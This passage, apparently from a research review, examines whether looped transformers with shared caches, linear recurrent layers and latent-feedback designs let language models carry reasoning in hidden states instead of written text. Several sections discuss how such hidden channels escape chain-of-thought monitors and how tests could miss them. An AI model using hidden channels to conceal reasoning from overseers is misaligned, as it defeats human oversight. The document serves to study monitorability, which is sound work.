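| Cache policy | What loop 1 reads from the previous token | Loops added to the longest path per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | loop 1 | 0 |
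| First loop only | loop 1 | 0 |
| Deepest entry, only if the matching one is missing | loop 1 | 0 |
| Five slots in rotation | loop 6 | 5 |
| Deepest entry, for every loop | loop 10 | 9 |
| Average of all loops | a mix of loops 1 to 10 | 9 |
| Last loop only | loop 10 | 9 |

### Scores with shared caches

Sharing the cache did not lower Huginn's scores on two benchmarks, even though the model was not trained for it. Huginn scored 5.86 with four cache slots on a conversation benchmark, compared with 5.63 normally, and Geiping and colleagues saw no loss on the GSM8K word problems. The small gain on one benchmark is not evidence that the link lets the model reason further.

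Zhu and colleagues tested several policies on the smaller Ouro model. They shared the cache only while the model generated its answer.

| Entries kept | GSM8K | MATH500 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.9 | 82.4 | 4× |
| First loop only | 18.7 | 8.4 | 1× |
| Average of the loops | 78.7 | 78.5 | 1× |
| Last loop only | 78.9 | 80.4 | 1× |

Keeping only the last loop's cache lowers accuracy very slightly on GSM8K and by two points on MATH500. It also creates the same kind of path between tokens as Huginn's rotating slots. Loop 1 at each new token reads the previous token's loop 4 cache, so each token adds three loops to the path, or 72 executed layers in this model. Keeping only the first loop's cache doesn't create this path, but it ruins a model that wasn't trained that way.

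Other researchers got very different results for last-loop sharing in Ouro. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, report that the smaller model's score on a broad set of language tasks fell from 54.6 to 25.2, while Huginn's fell only from 41.0 to 40.5. The treatment of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhu and colleagues lost more than ten points on GSM8K when they shared caches while reading the prompt. But Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, cite an earlier study in which sharing also made Ouro's GSM8K score collapse. Zhu and colleagues' table is therefore weak evidence that Ouro can safely use last-loop sharing.

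### Why some models tolerate a link they never trained with

During parallel training and prompt processing, loop 1 at every token reads loop-1 cache entries, because the last-loop entries do not exist yet. For this reason, *LoopCache* (2026) calls last-loop sharing incompatible with standard training. If a model switches to last-loop sharing when it generates text, its early loops receive input that they did not receive in training.

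Whether this does harm depends largely on whether the hidden states settle. Huang and colleagues compare two ways of updating the current token's state $h$:

$$h^{r+1} = f(h^r;\, C^r) \qquad\qquad \tilde h^{r+1} = f(\tilde h^r;\, C^*)$$

On the left, loop $r$ reads the earlier tokens' entries from the same loop, $C^r$. On the right, every loop reads the entries those tokens settle on, $C^*$. Huang and colleagues prove that both versions reach the same final state, though through different intermediate states, if the earlier entries settle and each loop shrinks any difference between two states by at least a fixed factor.

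Training with random loop counts encourages this, because the last layers have to make good predictions from the state after any number of loops. Leng and colleagues tested small eight-loop models generating token by token, and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. Switching to last-loop sharing changed the error from 0.8465 to 0.8463 in a model trained with random counts, but raised it from 0.848 to 0.880 in the same model trained with a fixed count. That was worse than a comparable model with no loops. Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure in a 1.6-billion-parameter model with a fixed loop count. Its GSM8K score fell from 50.6 to 21.2.

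Training with random loop counts does not always make a model tolerate cache sharing. Prairie and colleagues examined four sizes of Parcae, a family of looped models trained this way, and only the two smaller models tolerated sharing. The damage in the larger models came from the first layer of the first loop, where sharing pushed every token's state in almost the same direction. Adding one fixed correction to all tokens repaired nearly all of the damage. In the 770-million-parameter model, sharing raised perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 11.86 to 34.24, and the correction lowered it to 11.87.

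### Whether models use the path

A path in the architecture shows what a model could compute. To use the path for a long hidden calculation, the model would have to store an intermediate result in a late loop, read it in an early loop at the next token, and do the next step there.

The results on sharing suggest that these models don't rely on the extra depth for ordinary text. If they did, cutting the link should change their predictions, but Leng and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to error. In the two Parcae models that tolerate sharing, Prairie and colleagues found that it changed the final hidden states by less than 2% on average. The shift in the larger models isn't a sign of hidden reasoning either, because it is nearly the same for every token and so can't carry the result of a particular calculation.

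Huang and colleagues also measured how many loops each token in Huginn needs before its state settles. If each token had to wait for a finished result from the one before, later tokens would need more loops. The correlation between loop count and position was only 0.14, and some tokens settled before earlier ones. But ordinary text rarely requires a hundred dependent steps that aren't written out, so a model could pass all these tests and still use the link between tokens on a problem that requires such steps.

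Last-loop sharing might even let a model carry a computation from token to token without special training. In a model that settles, each token's final state depends on the final states of the tokens before it. Keeping track of a chess game has the same form, and a looped model with separate caches can do it only until it runs out of executed layers. With last-loop sharing, the same learned update could continue for as long as the model generates text. It is uncertain whether the update would stay accurate, because errors built up quickly when small looped models ran past their training length.

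Training with the link open would more directly teach the model to use it. The model would generate token by token with the shared cache, and the training signal would flow back through the link and reward late loops for storing the information needed for the next token. Prairie and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible because it gives up parallel training. Their alternative, BeNice!, trains the first loop to make good predictions while it reads the last loop's entries. After this training, the largest Parcae model scored 37.4 on the collection of language tasks with or without sharing. This meets their goal of saving memory without losing quality, but it shows no benefit from the extra depth.

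*LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* comes closer to training the model to use this link. During training, each text goes through the model twice. The first pass uses separate caches, and in the second, every loop reads the final cache entries from the first pass. The training signal also reaches those entries, so the model can learn both to write useful results and to read them. But with two parallel passes, a result can pass from a late loop to an early one only once, whereas during generation this can happen at every token.

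In that experiment the shared cache still performed slightly worse than separate ones, raising a mid-sized model's prediction error from 3.283 to 3.335. An added training term that keeps the entries from the two passes similar reduced the gap to about 0.01. This term probably also discourages use of the link, since it penalizes entries for differing from those the model computes without the link. Four passes did no better than two passes with the added term at equal training compute. In another comparison, shared entries from late in the computation gave lower error than early ones, but only after about four times as much training. The paper does not attribute this difference to the link alone.

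Reinforcement learning might teach a model to make more use of the link between tokens, because the model already generates text token by token during that stage. If it generates with a shared cache, the link is active while it produces the text that is rewarded. Huang and colleagues note, however, that training usually runs the model a second time to compute the update. If that second run processes the finished text in parallel with separate caches, the training signal cannot pass through the link.

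A fairly simple experiment could settle whether a given model uses the path. Researchers would give the model a calculation that has no shortcut and needs more dependent steps than its executed layers allow, and have it write only filler before its answer. They would run the test once with the shared cache and once with separate caches. If the model succeeded only with the shared cache, it would be carrying the calculation forward in hidden form. None of these teams reports such a result.

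## Recurrent state kept inside a layer

Recurrent layers are designed to carry hidden results to later tokens, whereas cache sharing does so as a side effect of saving memory. Each recurrent layer keeps a state that it updates at every token and passes to the same layer at the next position. The state has a fixed size, so it takes no more memory as the text gets longer, unlike a key-value cache, which keeps growing. Some of the largest open models now use recurrent layers in place of most of their attention layers to save this memory.

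A layer's running state can last as long as the text does. Whether this lets the model reason at length without writing anything down depends on how the layer updates the state.

### Sideways and up, but never down

The update has the general form that Mozer and colleagues use for any state that changes with each new input:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the layer's running state at position $t$, and $x_t$ is the vector from the layer below. In a classic recurrent neural network, $f$ multiplies the previous state $s_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ by learned matrices, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1.

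If all four layers of the toy model are recurrent, the state at layer 3 of position 4 can draw on the following:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | not yet computed |
| Layer 3 | within reach | within reach | within reach | **current state** |
| Layer 2 | within reach | within reach | within reach | within reach |
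| Layer 1 | within reach | within reach | within reach | within reach |

If layer 3 keeps a recurrent state, it can use its own states from earlier tokens, which it can't do in an ordinary transformer, but it still can't use those of layer 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe hidden paths through a model with this kind of recurrence as going only up or to the right, with at most one step up per layer and one step right per token.

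The steps to the right could matter a great deal because they form a chain with no fixed limit. In the twelve-step calculation, the top layer finishes step 4 at the first position. If its update can be any function, it can do step 5 at the second position, step 6 at the third, and so on to step 12 at the ninth. The model could write eight dots and then the answer. This works only if the top layer's own weights can do every remaining step, and it is slower than sending the result back to the bottom layer, which would allow four steps per token.

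### The linear updates in current models

The recurrent layers in today's large models mostly use a much narrower kind of update:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + b_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ and the vector $b_t$ may depend on the current input $x_t$ but not on the previous state, so the update is linear in the state. The model still has nonlinear functions elsewhere, such as its feedforward blocks, but their outputs pass to the next layer and never return to the running state they came from. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) stress in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that applying a nonlinear function to a layer's output, as Mamba does, does not make the layer a classic recurrent network. For that, the function would have to act inside every state update.

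Mamba is the best known of the state-space models, a family of designs built on this linear update. Its $A_t$ is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier. The multiplier is between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. A value near 1 preserves the number, and a value near 0 erases it.

DeltaNet uses its state as a small lookup memory. The state is a matrix $S$ that stores values under keys, and for a new key $k_t$ (a vector of length one) and value $v_t$ the update is

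$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}$$

The term $S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t$ is the value that the memory currently returns for this key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and writes the difference, scaled by $\beta_t$. Suppose the memory holds "kitchen" under "Alice", and Alice then goes into the garden. With $\beta_t = 1$, the layer removes "kitchen" and stores "garden" in its place. This looks more elaborate than Mamba's update, but it is still linear, because rearranging it gives

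$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole memory by one factor before each write, so that old entries fade. Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, gives each row of the memory its own factor. If all the factors are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes. The finer control seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points.

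KDA is named after the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on KDA. The model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use ordinary attention. According to *Kimi K3*, a technical summary by the research firm SemiAnalysis, every fourth layer and the last one use ordinary attention. The ordinary attention layers let the model look up earlier tokens exactly, which a fixed-size memory does not always allow.

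### Eight updates in three rounds

Two linear updates in a row amount to a single linear update:

$$s_2 = A_2(A_1 s_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\, s_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

The hardware can compute $A_2 A_1$ and $A_2 b_1 + b_2$ without $s_0$, so it can combine updates from the middle of a text before it finishes processing the beginning.

Take again the problem of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A single number is enough for the state, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. For the digit 0 the update is $s \to s$ ("keep"), and for the digit 1 it is $s \to -s + 1$ ("flip"). Two flips give $-(-s+1)+1 = s$, which is a keep. For the string 10110110, the eight updates combine as follows:

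| Round | Combined updates |
|---|---|
| Start | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, flip, keep |
| 1 | flip (1–2), keep (3–4), flip (5–6), flip (7–8) |
| 2 | flip (1–4), keep (5–8) |
| 3 | flip (1–8) |

The combined update is a flip, so a state that starts at 0 ends at 1, which is correct because the string contains five 1s, an odd number. Combining updates in pairs takes three rounds, while going digit by digit takes eight dependent steps. Training also needs the intermediate states, which come from the same combined updates. For example, the state after six digits comes from combining the update for positions 1–4 with the one for positions 5–6. $T$ updates need about $\log_2 T$ rounds, or 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens and 20 for about a million.

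The classic recurrent network does not allow this. Two successive updates give $\tanh(a_2 \tanh(a_1 s + b_1) + b_2)$, which no single tanh update can reproduce, and a thousand updates give a thousand nested functions. If the state can take only a few values, updates can still be combined, because a table can list where each value ends up and two tables combine into one of the same size. But a state of several thousand numbers has too many possible values for a table, and no general method is known for combining its updates into one.

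If the model that writes dots has linear recurrent layers, each layer updates its state 1,024 times over 1,024 dots, but ten rounds of combination would give the same result. The layer therefore cannot be carrying out a calculation that needs 1,024 dependent steps. Ten rounds is not much more than attention already uses, since adding up values from 1,024 positions in pairs also takes ten. DeltaNet's updates need somewhat more depth because every round multiplies full matrices, so Redwood Research rates the added depth in Kimi K3 as moderate but "somewhat concerning".

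Kimi K3 also still writes out its reasoning. Moonshot AI warns that the model's output may become highly unstable if software fails to pass the earlier reasoning back to it. This instability may partly result from the kind of input the model was trained on, but one would not expect it if the running state had replaced the written reasoning.

### Tracking state no better than a transformer

Merrill and colleagues proved that the common state-space models, S4 (an older design that uses the same matrix at every token) and Mamba, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown for transformers. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input, given gates that can check whether enough of their inputs are on. Before 2024, researchers had often assumed that state-space models could keep track of a changing situation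 in a way transformers could not, and the proof showed that these models can't.

The proof writes the state as a sum in which each earlier input is multiplied by all the matrices that came after it. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so these products reduce to ordinary numbers multiplied in any order, and a circuit of this kind can multiply a long list of numbers at fixed depth. Processing the text one token at a time therefore doesn't let the model compute anything a shallow circuit can't.

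One problem probably outside the class is following five balls through a series of swaps, such as "swap balls 1 and 3, then swap balls 3 and 5", and saying where ball 5 ends up. The order of the swaps matters. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is at least as hard if the notation gives only the squares a piece moves from and to. These results rest on a widely believed but unproven conjecture. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they do not rule out a deep model tracking a game of ordinary length.

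Merrill and colleagues looked for the fewest layers that would reach 90% accuracy on three tracking tasks. Each task had 60 possible updates, so none was harder just because it had more to memorize. A classic recurrent network needed one layer for all three tasks at every length tested. On the two tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer, so their recurrence gave some practical benefit. One of these two tasks has a fixed-depth solution in theory, so either these models cannot represent it or training failed to find it.

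### Updates that can flip and swap

Mamba cannot even do the flips in the example above, because a flip multiplies the state by −1 and Mamba's multipliers are never negative. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a string of 1s. If the multiplier is positive or zero, the state either keeps growing or approaches a fixed value, and with limited numerical precision, successive states eventually become indistinguishable. With a multiplier of −1, the state alternates between two values throughout the string, however long it is.

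For DeltaNet, the numbers that matter are the eigenvalues of its matrix, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions. Along the key, the factor is $1 - \beta_t$. The standard design keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so this factor is never negative, and Grazzi and colleagues prove that such a model cannot count odd and even over strings of any length. Their remedy is to let $\beta_t$ go up to 2. For a state with two entries and the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two settings give

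$$I - k k^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2 k k^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix averages the two entries and so loses track of which was which. The second swaps them, as the ball problem requires.

Grazzi and colleagues trained small models with diagonal matrices on strings of up to 40 digits and tested them on strings of up to 256. Allowing negative multipliers raised accuracy from chance to perfect. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the same change had little effect on general language modelling, and it made DeltaNet better at predicting code and mathematics.

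RWKV-7, another linear recurrent design, uses a more flexible matrix than DeltaNet. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists a construction in which four RWKV-7 layers can imitate any machine with a finite number of states. The construction needs updates that can amplify the state, so it may be unstable. Standard KDA keeps its factors at zero or above and has the same limit on counting as the original DeltaNet. *Complex KDA* lets both the factors and $\beta_t$ take the wider ranges, which allows a single update to rotate the state. One layer can then follow any rearrangement of four objects, and three layers can follow any rearrangement of any number of objects.

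Training does not always produce these solutions. After training on sequences of up to 32 updates, the modified KDA generalized well to longer sequences with three objects and less well with four. It did not learn the hardest five-object task from ordinary random initialization. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 54.1% on common-sense benchmarks, the same as standard KDA. Better tracking evidently does little to raise these scores, so developers have only a weak reason to adopt the modified version.

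All these extended models are still linear, so their updates still combine in pairs. They can follow the five balls through a million swaps, but about twenty rounds of matrix multiplication can do the same. They would still have to write out intermediate results for the planning problems that probably have no shallow solution.

### What parallel training rules out

The limit on how long a looped model can track a state is one case of a general rule from Mozer and colleagues. Any model that can train on all positions of a text in parallel is limited in how it can update its state. If training gets through $T$ positions in far fewer than $T$ rounds, the final state depends on far fewer than $T$ steps in sequence, but an arbitrary update $f$ may need all $T$. No such model can therefore run an arbitrary update indefinitely, though some can track more than others. For example, DeltaNet with negative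 eigenvalues can track things that Mamba cannot.

Outsiders can therefore usefully ask whether a new design has to be trained token by token. The answer applies to generation only if the model computes the same thing during generation as in training. Linear recurrent layers compute the same thing, apart from rounding, whether they run one token at a time or in combined rounds. Huginn with a shared cache computes something different when it generates text, because the links from late loops to early ones appear only during generation.

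The rule also explains why developers have mostly stayed with updates that collapse. But the slowness of token-by-token training may not keep them from designs that remove written reasoning for much longer. Mozer and colleagues suggest doing most of the training on an ordinary parallel transformer and adding recurrent links only in a later stage, so that the slow part is short.

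## Feeding hidden states forward while still writing text

Most current designs with latent feedback add the recurrent link late in training, roughly as Mozer and colleagues suggest. The link sends back a deep hidden state, which passes up through the layers and their nonlinear functions again, unlike the running state of a linear recurrent layer.

### The Feedback Transformer

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, built the model that later work on latent feedback starts from. Their Feedback Transformer merges the hidden states of all layers at a position into one memory vector:

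$$m_t = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \text{Softmax}(w^l)\, x_t^l$$

The model learns one weight $w^l$ per layer, and a softmax makes the weights sum to 1. Every layer at later positions attends to these memory vectors instead of the states from the layer below. In the toy grid, layer 1 at position 4 can therefore read a mixture that includes layer 4 at positions 1 to 3. The cache is also smaller because all layers share one memory.

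One of their tests used short programs of 100 statements, such as "x=5", "y--" and "if x=4: y++". The model had to track every variable, and whether a conditional statement changes a value depends on the statements before it. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 33.7 | 37.5 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 47.4 | 29.1 |
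| LSTM (a classic recurrent network) | 82.8 | 32.1 |
| Feedback Transformer | 99.1 | 92.6 |

The LSTM has to fit all the variables into a single vector and fails when there are five. The Feedback Transformer keeps a memory vector for every position, so it can update a value and look up old ones.

This design must finish computing one token's memory before it can start on the next token, in training as well as in generation. Training therefore can't process a sequence's tokens in parallel, which is the main reason work on the idea stayed small-scale for several years.

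### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, leaves attention and the cache as they are and changes only what enters the bottom layer. An ordinary transformer puts in the embedding $e_t$ of the token it has just sampled, meaning that token's vector from the lookup table. The full-bandwidth transformer combines this embedding with $h_{t-1}$, the top-layer state from which it sampled the token:

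$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

$W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ turns each number in $W^G e_t$ into a factor between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry is passed on.

Wang and colleagues chose this lopsided arrangement because they expected that simply adding the two would fail. Feedback training starts from a model that already works well on tokens alone, so the model might learn to ignore the hidden state. A smaller experiment showed no sign of this, and adding the two worked about as well as the lopsided arrangement.

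In the ordinary transformer, layer 3 at position 4 has nine earlier states within reach, all from lower layers. With latent feedback, the set becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{lf}}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') \mid t' < t,\ 0 \le \ell' \le L\}$$

Every layer $\ell$ at position 4, including the lowest, can now draw on all five rows at the three earlier positions, fifteen states in total. Much of this access is indirect, because results from the deeper layers must fit into the single vector fed back from the top layer.

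Prompt tokens and generated tokens get different treatment. Suppose the prompt has three tokens:

| Position | What enters the bottom layer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (prompt) | the token's embedding only |
| 4 (first generated token) | the token's embedding, combined with the top state of position 3 |
| 5 (second generated token) | the token's embedding, combined with the top state of position 4 |

The model processes the prompt in one parallel run, as usual, and the feedback starts with the first token it writes. A user can also run the prompt a second time, combining each token with the top state from the first run at the previous position. This passes the whole prompt through the stack again, but as with shared caches, a long hidden chain can build up only while the model writes.

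The feedback adds very little computation at this stage, since the model has already computed the state it sends back. In a speed test on one Nvidia H100 chip, generation slowed from 214 to 209 tokens per second.

### A second channel beside the text

For the twelve-step calculation, an ordinary four-layer transformer needs three passes and has to write the results of steps 4 and 8. With latent feedback, the first pass computes steps 1 to 4 and sends the result to the bottom layer as a hidden state for the next pass. The second pass does steps 5 to 8, and the third does steps 9 to 12. The number of passes is the same, and Wang and colleagues stress that the total depth of decoding does not grow. But the model can write two dots before the answer instead of those intermediate results, compared with the eight dots needed with sideways recurrence.

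These models write ordinary text at every step, but they also carry information forward in hidden states that nobody can read directly. An observer who sees only the output cannot tell that this second channel exists. In every training stage that Wang and colleagues describe, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. This keeps the output fluent and in plain language, but it gives the model no incentive to put its intermediate results into words.

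This feedback does carry information to the bottom layer. In one test, the input gave a required count and a completed count, followed by up to 256 irrelevant lines and a final colon. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the bottom layer's input at the colon whether the two counts matched. Without feedback, that input is the same every time, so the classifier can only guess. With feedback from the previous position, it was right 99.6% of the time. They rightly caution that information can be present in a state without the model using it.

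They also warn that latent feedback increases the amount of unwritten computation between two steps of a chain of thought, which makes monitoring harder. They suggest building monitors that read the hidden states.

### Training in several passes

A normally trained model has never received a hidden state as input, so nobody can simply switch this feedback on. Training with the actual feedback would mean computing one token at a time, since position 500 needs the finished hidden state from position 499.

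Multi-pass training approximates that process while keeping all positions parallel. The first pass is an ordinary run over the text with no feedback. The second pass moves every top-layer state one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs the whole stack again. A third pass does the same with the states from the second:

$$h_t^{(k)} = f\left(e_t \otimes h_{t-1}^{(k-1)}\right)$$

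Here $f$ is the full stack (which also attends to earlier positions), $\otimes$ is the gated combination from above, and $k$ is the pass number. Every state that a pass needs is ready before the pass begins, so all positions can be computed in parallel. Each pass also has to predict the next token, and the training signal flows back through the link, which trains the model to store useful information in its top-layer state.

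The result is exact only near the start of a text. In pass 2, position 2 receives the same state it would in generation, but position 3 still receives one computed without feedback and gets the right one in pass 3. A text of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 passes to be exact throughout. In practice, the states settle much sooner, after three passes in Wang and colleagues' experiments. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), which adds the hidden state to the embedding instead of gating it, also reports that two to three passes come close.

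Each extra pass takes about as long as the first. A training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with a single pass for the first 75% of the run and added feedback only for the last quarter.

Stability over many passes depended on the mix of passes in that last quarter. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, with 75% single-pass and 25% two-pass batches, did well at two passes. But its hidden states and prediction error became unstable when it ran more passes, a test of how the feedback would behave over a long generated text. Replacing 3% of all batches with three-pass ones kept the error flat through 30 passes, and through 1,000 in a longer test.

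They do not know exactly why such a small change is enough. A plausible reason is that a model trained with two passes reads only states produced without feedback. The third pass is the first in which it reads states that feedback has already altered, which are the only kind it reads during generation.

With 400 billion training tokens, however, the same mix became unstable again, and the researchers had to use three passes throughout the last quarter, or four in the final stage, to repair it. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained full-bandwidth transformers with only two passes. In the one they examined, the error rose slightly after the second pass and then levelled off. So three-pass batches are probably not always necessary, but nobody has a rule for when they are.

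*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes another way to avoid this obstacle. An existing language model first reads the training text, and its predictions for each next token are turned into a hidden state that accompanies the input. The new model learns to predict both the next token and the next hidden state of this kind. Training needs no repeated passes because all the input states are available in advance. Models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters did better than ordinary transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and at least as well as those trained with the same amount of computation.

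### What the feedback gains

Wang and colleagues compared their 1-billion-parameter models with ordinary ones after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The scores below are percentages of problems solved. For the two coding benchmarks, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400B, feedback off | Feedback on for the answer | Feedback on for prompt and answer |
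|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

With the feedback off, the model performs about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same amount of text. Switching it on, with the same weights, adds 0.7 to 5 points. The gain therefore comes from using the hidden channel while the model writes, not just from more thorough training. Xiong and colleagues found the same when they measured prediction error. Before instruction tuning, the results were less consistent, and feedback did not reliably help on MATH-500.

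Wang and colleagues estimate that the overall benefit is about what an ordinary transformer would gain from 1.5 times as much training text. The model in the table also took 1.5 times as much computation to train as an ordinary model trained on 400 billion tokens. A developer with enough good text could therefore get about the same result by using the extra computation to train an ordinary transformer on more text.

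Xiong and colleagues are less positive. In their tests, the full-bandwidth transformer gave the same benefit as training on 1.18 times as much text, but required about 25% more training computation. They see latent feedback mainly as a way to get more out of a fixed dataset or model size. That still makes it attractive to companies that are running short of new text or want a small model because it is cheap to serve.

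Latent feedback also interferes with speculative decoding, which many servers use to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all in one parallel run. A latent-feedback model can't properly check the third drafted token without the top-layer state of the second, which it is still computing in the same run. *Feedback Shortcut* (2026) uses stand-ins for the missing states, which makes parallel checking possible again with some loss of quality.

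### Other places to take the state from and put it

Several designs share the basic idea and differ in the path they open.

| Design | What it sends | Where it lands | How it is trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Transformer | a mixture of all layers, from every earlier position | attention in every layer | token by token |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | the previous position's top-layer state | the input to the bottom layer | one to three parallel passes, feedback mostly in the last quarter |
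| T²MLR | the previous position's state at a later middle layer | an earlier middle layer | up to 16 repeated runs through the middle layers |
| Attention Latent Feedback | the previous position's outputs at the same depth and deeper, plus its top-layer state | every attention and feedforward block, plus the input | two parallel passes in the last quarter |
| Recirculation | the previous position's state at a deep layer | one shallower layer | no training |

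Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, start from the finding that the middle layers do most of the abstract work, while the last layers prepare the choice of the next word. They send a middle-layer state back without letting it go through those last layers. The vector they carry forward is

$$R_t = \text{RMSNorm}\left(h_t^{\text{end}} + R_{t-1}\right)$$

where $h_t^{\text{end}}$ is the state at the layer where the link starts and RMSNorm rescales the sum to a standard size. Since $R_{t-1}$ is part of the sum, some of the old content survives even if the layers do nothing to preserve it. In pretraining, the link helped most when it spanned only about 20% of the network.

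They also added the link to SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, an existing open model, and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on GSM8K and 18.0% on MATH-500, compared with 35.8% and 12.8% after the same training without the link. A developer can thus add a hidden channel to a finished model, and an assessment of its chain of thought based on the original architecture would no longer apply.

Attention Latent Feedback, from November 2026, feeds back hidden states from multiple layers rather than just one. Xiong and colleagues first tried feeding back different single layers and found that one somewhat below the top gave slightly better predictions than the top layer in both models they tried. They then let every block read the previous position's outputs at its own depth and above, with learned weights.

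In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, this lowered the prediction error from 1.846 to 1.824, while the full-bandwidth transformer reached 1.832. Average accuracy on seventeen tasks was 45.1% without feedback, 46.3% with the full-bandwidth design and 47.0% with their design. The blocks mostly read outputs from just above their own depth. A version that averages the four nearest outputs kept about nine-tenths of the improvement in prediction error. All seventeen tasks involve choosing an option or giving a short answer, so they don't test what happens to long written reasoning.

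Recirculation, by a group that includes Mozer, is the most convenient approach. According to *Write Back the Δ* (2026), it takes a frozen model, rescales a deep layer's state to match a shallower one, and mixes the two in fixed proportions. This seems to contradict the claim that feedback can't be added without training, but a middle layer already takes hidden states as input. A rescaled state from a few layers higher is closer to that input than a hidden state is to the embeddings a bottom layer was trained on. *Write Back the Δ* still needed separate settings for each model family to keep the feedback stable, and it questions whether the full state should be sent back. An untrained link is unlikely to support long hidden calculations, since the model hasn't been trained to store intermediate results for it.

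### Shorter reasoning, under narrow conditions

If part of the work moves into the hidden channel, the written reasoning might get shorter, and Wang and colleagues report that it often does. In their clearest example, they asked the model for the last nonzero digit of 137/500 as a decimal. With feedback off, the model set up a long division and wrote more than 300 tokens before reaching 0.274. With feedback on, it wrote 137/500 = 0.274 and answered 4.

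The effect is strongest in base models prompted without worked examples. It is weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt includes such examples, and for the 137/500 problem it disappears after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples are responsible, because models without hidden-state feedback wrote them step by step, and a model that learns to imitate them also writes out its steps, regardless of how much information its hidden state could carry.

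Even in base models, the average lengths in tokens differ very little:

| Benchmark | Feedback off | On for the answer | On for prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 242 | 235 | 240 |
| MATH-500 | 620 | 607 | 600 |
| HumanEval | 132 | 138 | 144 |
| MBPP | 84 | 78 | 72 |

The mathematics answers are at most about 3% shorter and the HumanEval programs get longer, so the model has not come close to dropping its written reasoning.

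Shorter text is also weak evidence that reasoning has become hidden, because a model can save words by cutting headings, restatements and unnecessary steps. In another of the published examples, the task is to simplify $(10r^3)(4r^6)/8r^4$. The version with feedback is much shorter, but it still includes the intermediate result $40r^9$ and the final $5r^5$. It leaves out the separate treatment of the numbers and the exponents, which a reader hardly needs. The division of 137 by 500 is more likely to be a hidden step, but it is easy enough (doubling both numbers gives 274/1000) that a model might do it in a single pass without feedback.

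To show that a missing step had moved into the hidden channel, researchers would have to alter the hidden state at the point where the step is missing. They could replace it with the state from a similar problem and see whether the answer changes to match that problem, as Liang and colleagues did with looped models. The comparison of lengths does not include such a test.

Unchanged length would not be reassuring either, because an instruction-tuned model could write a familiar-looking solution of the same length while doing part of the work in the hidden channel. This is arguably the worse case for a monitor, since nothing in the text would hint at it. A coverage test, which checks whether the text contains the steps that lead to the answer, would catch some missing steps but not hidden reasoning that runs alongside a complete written solution.

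### How long a hidden chain the models use

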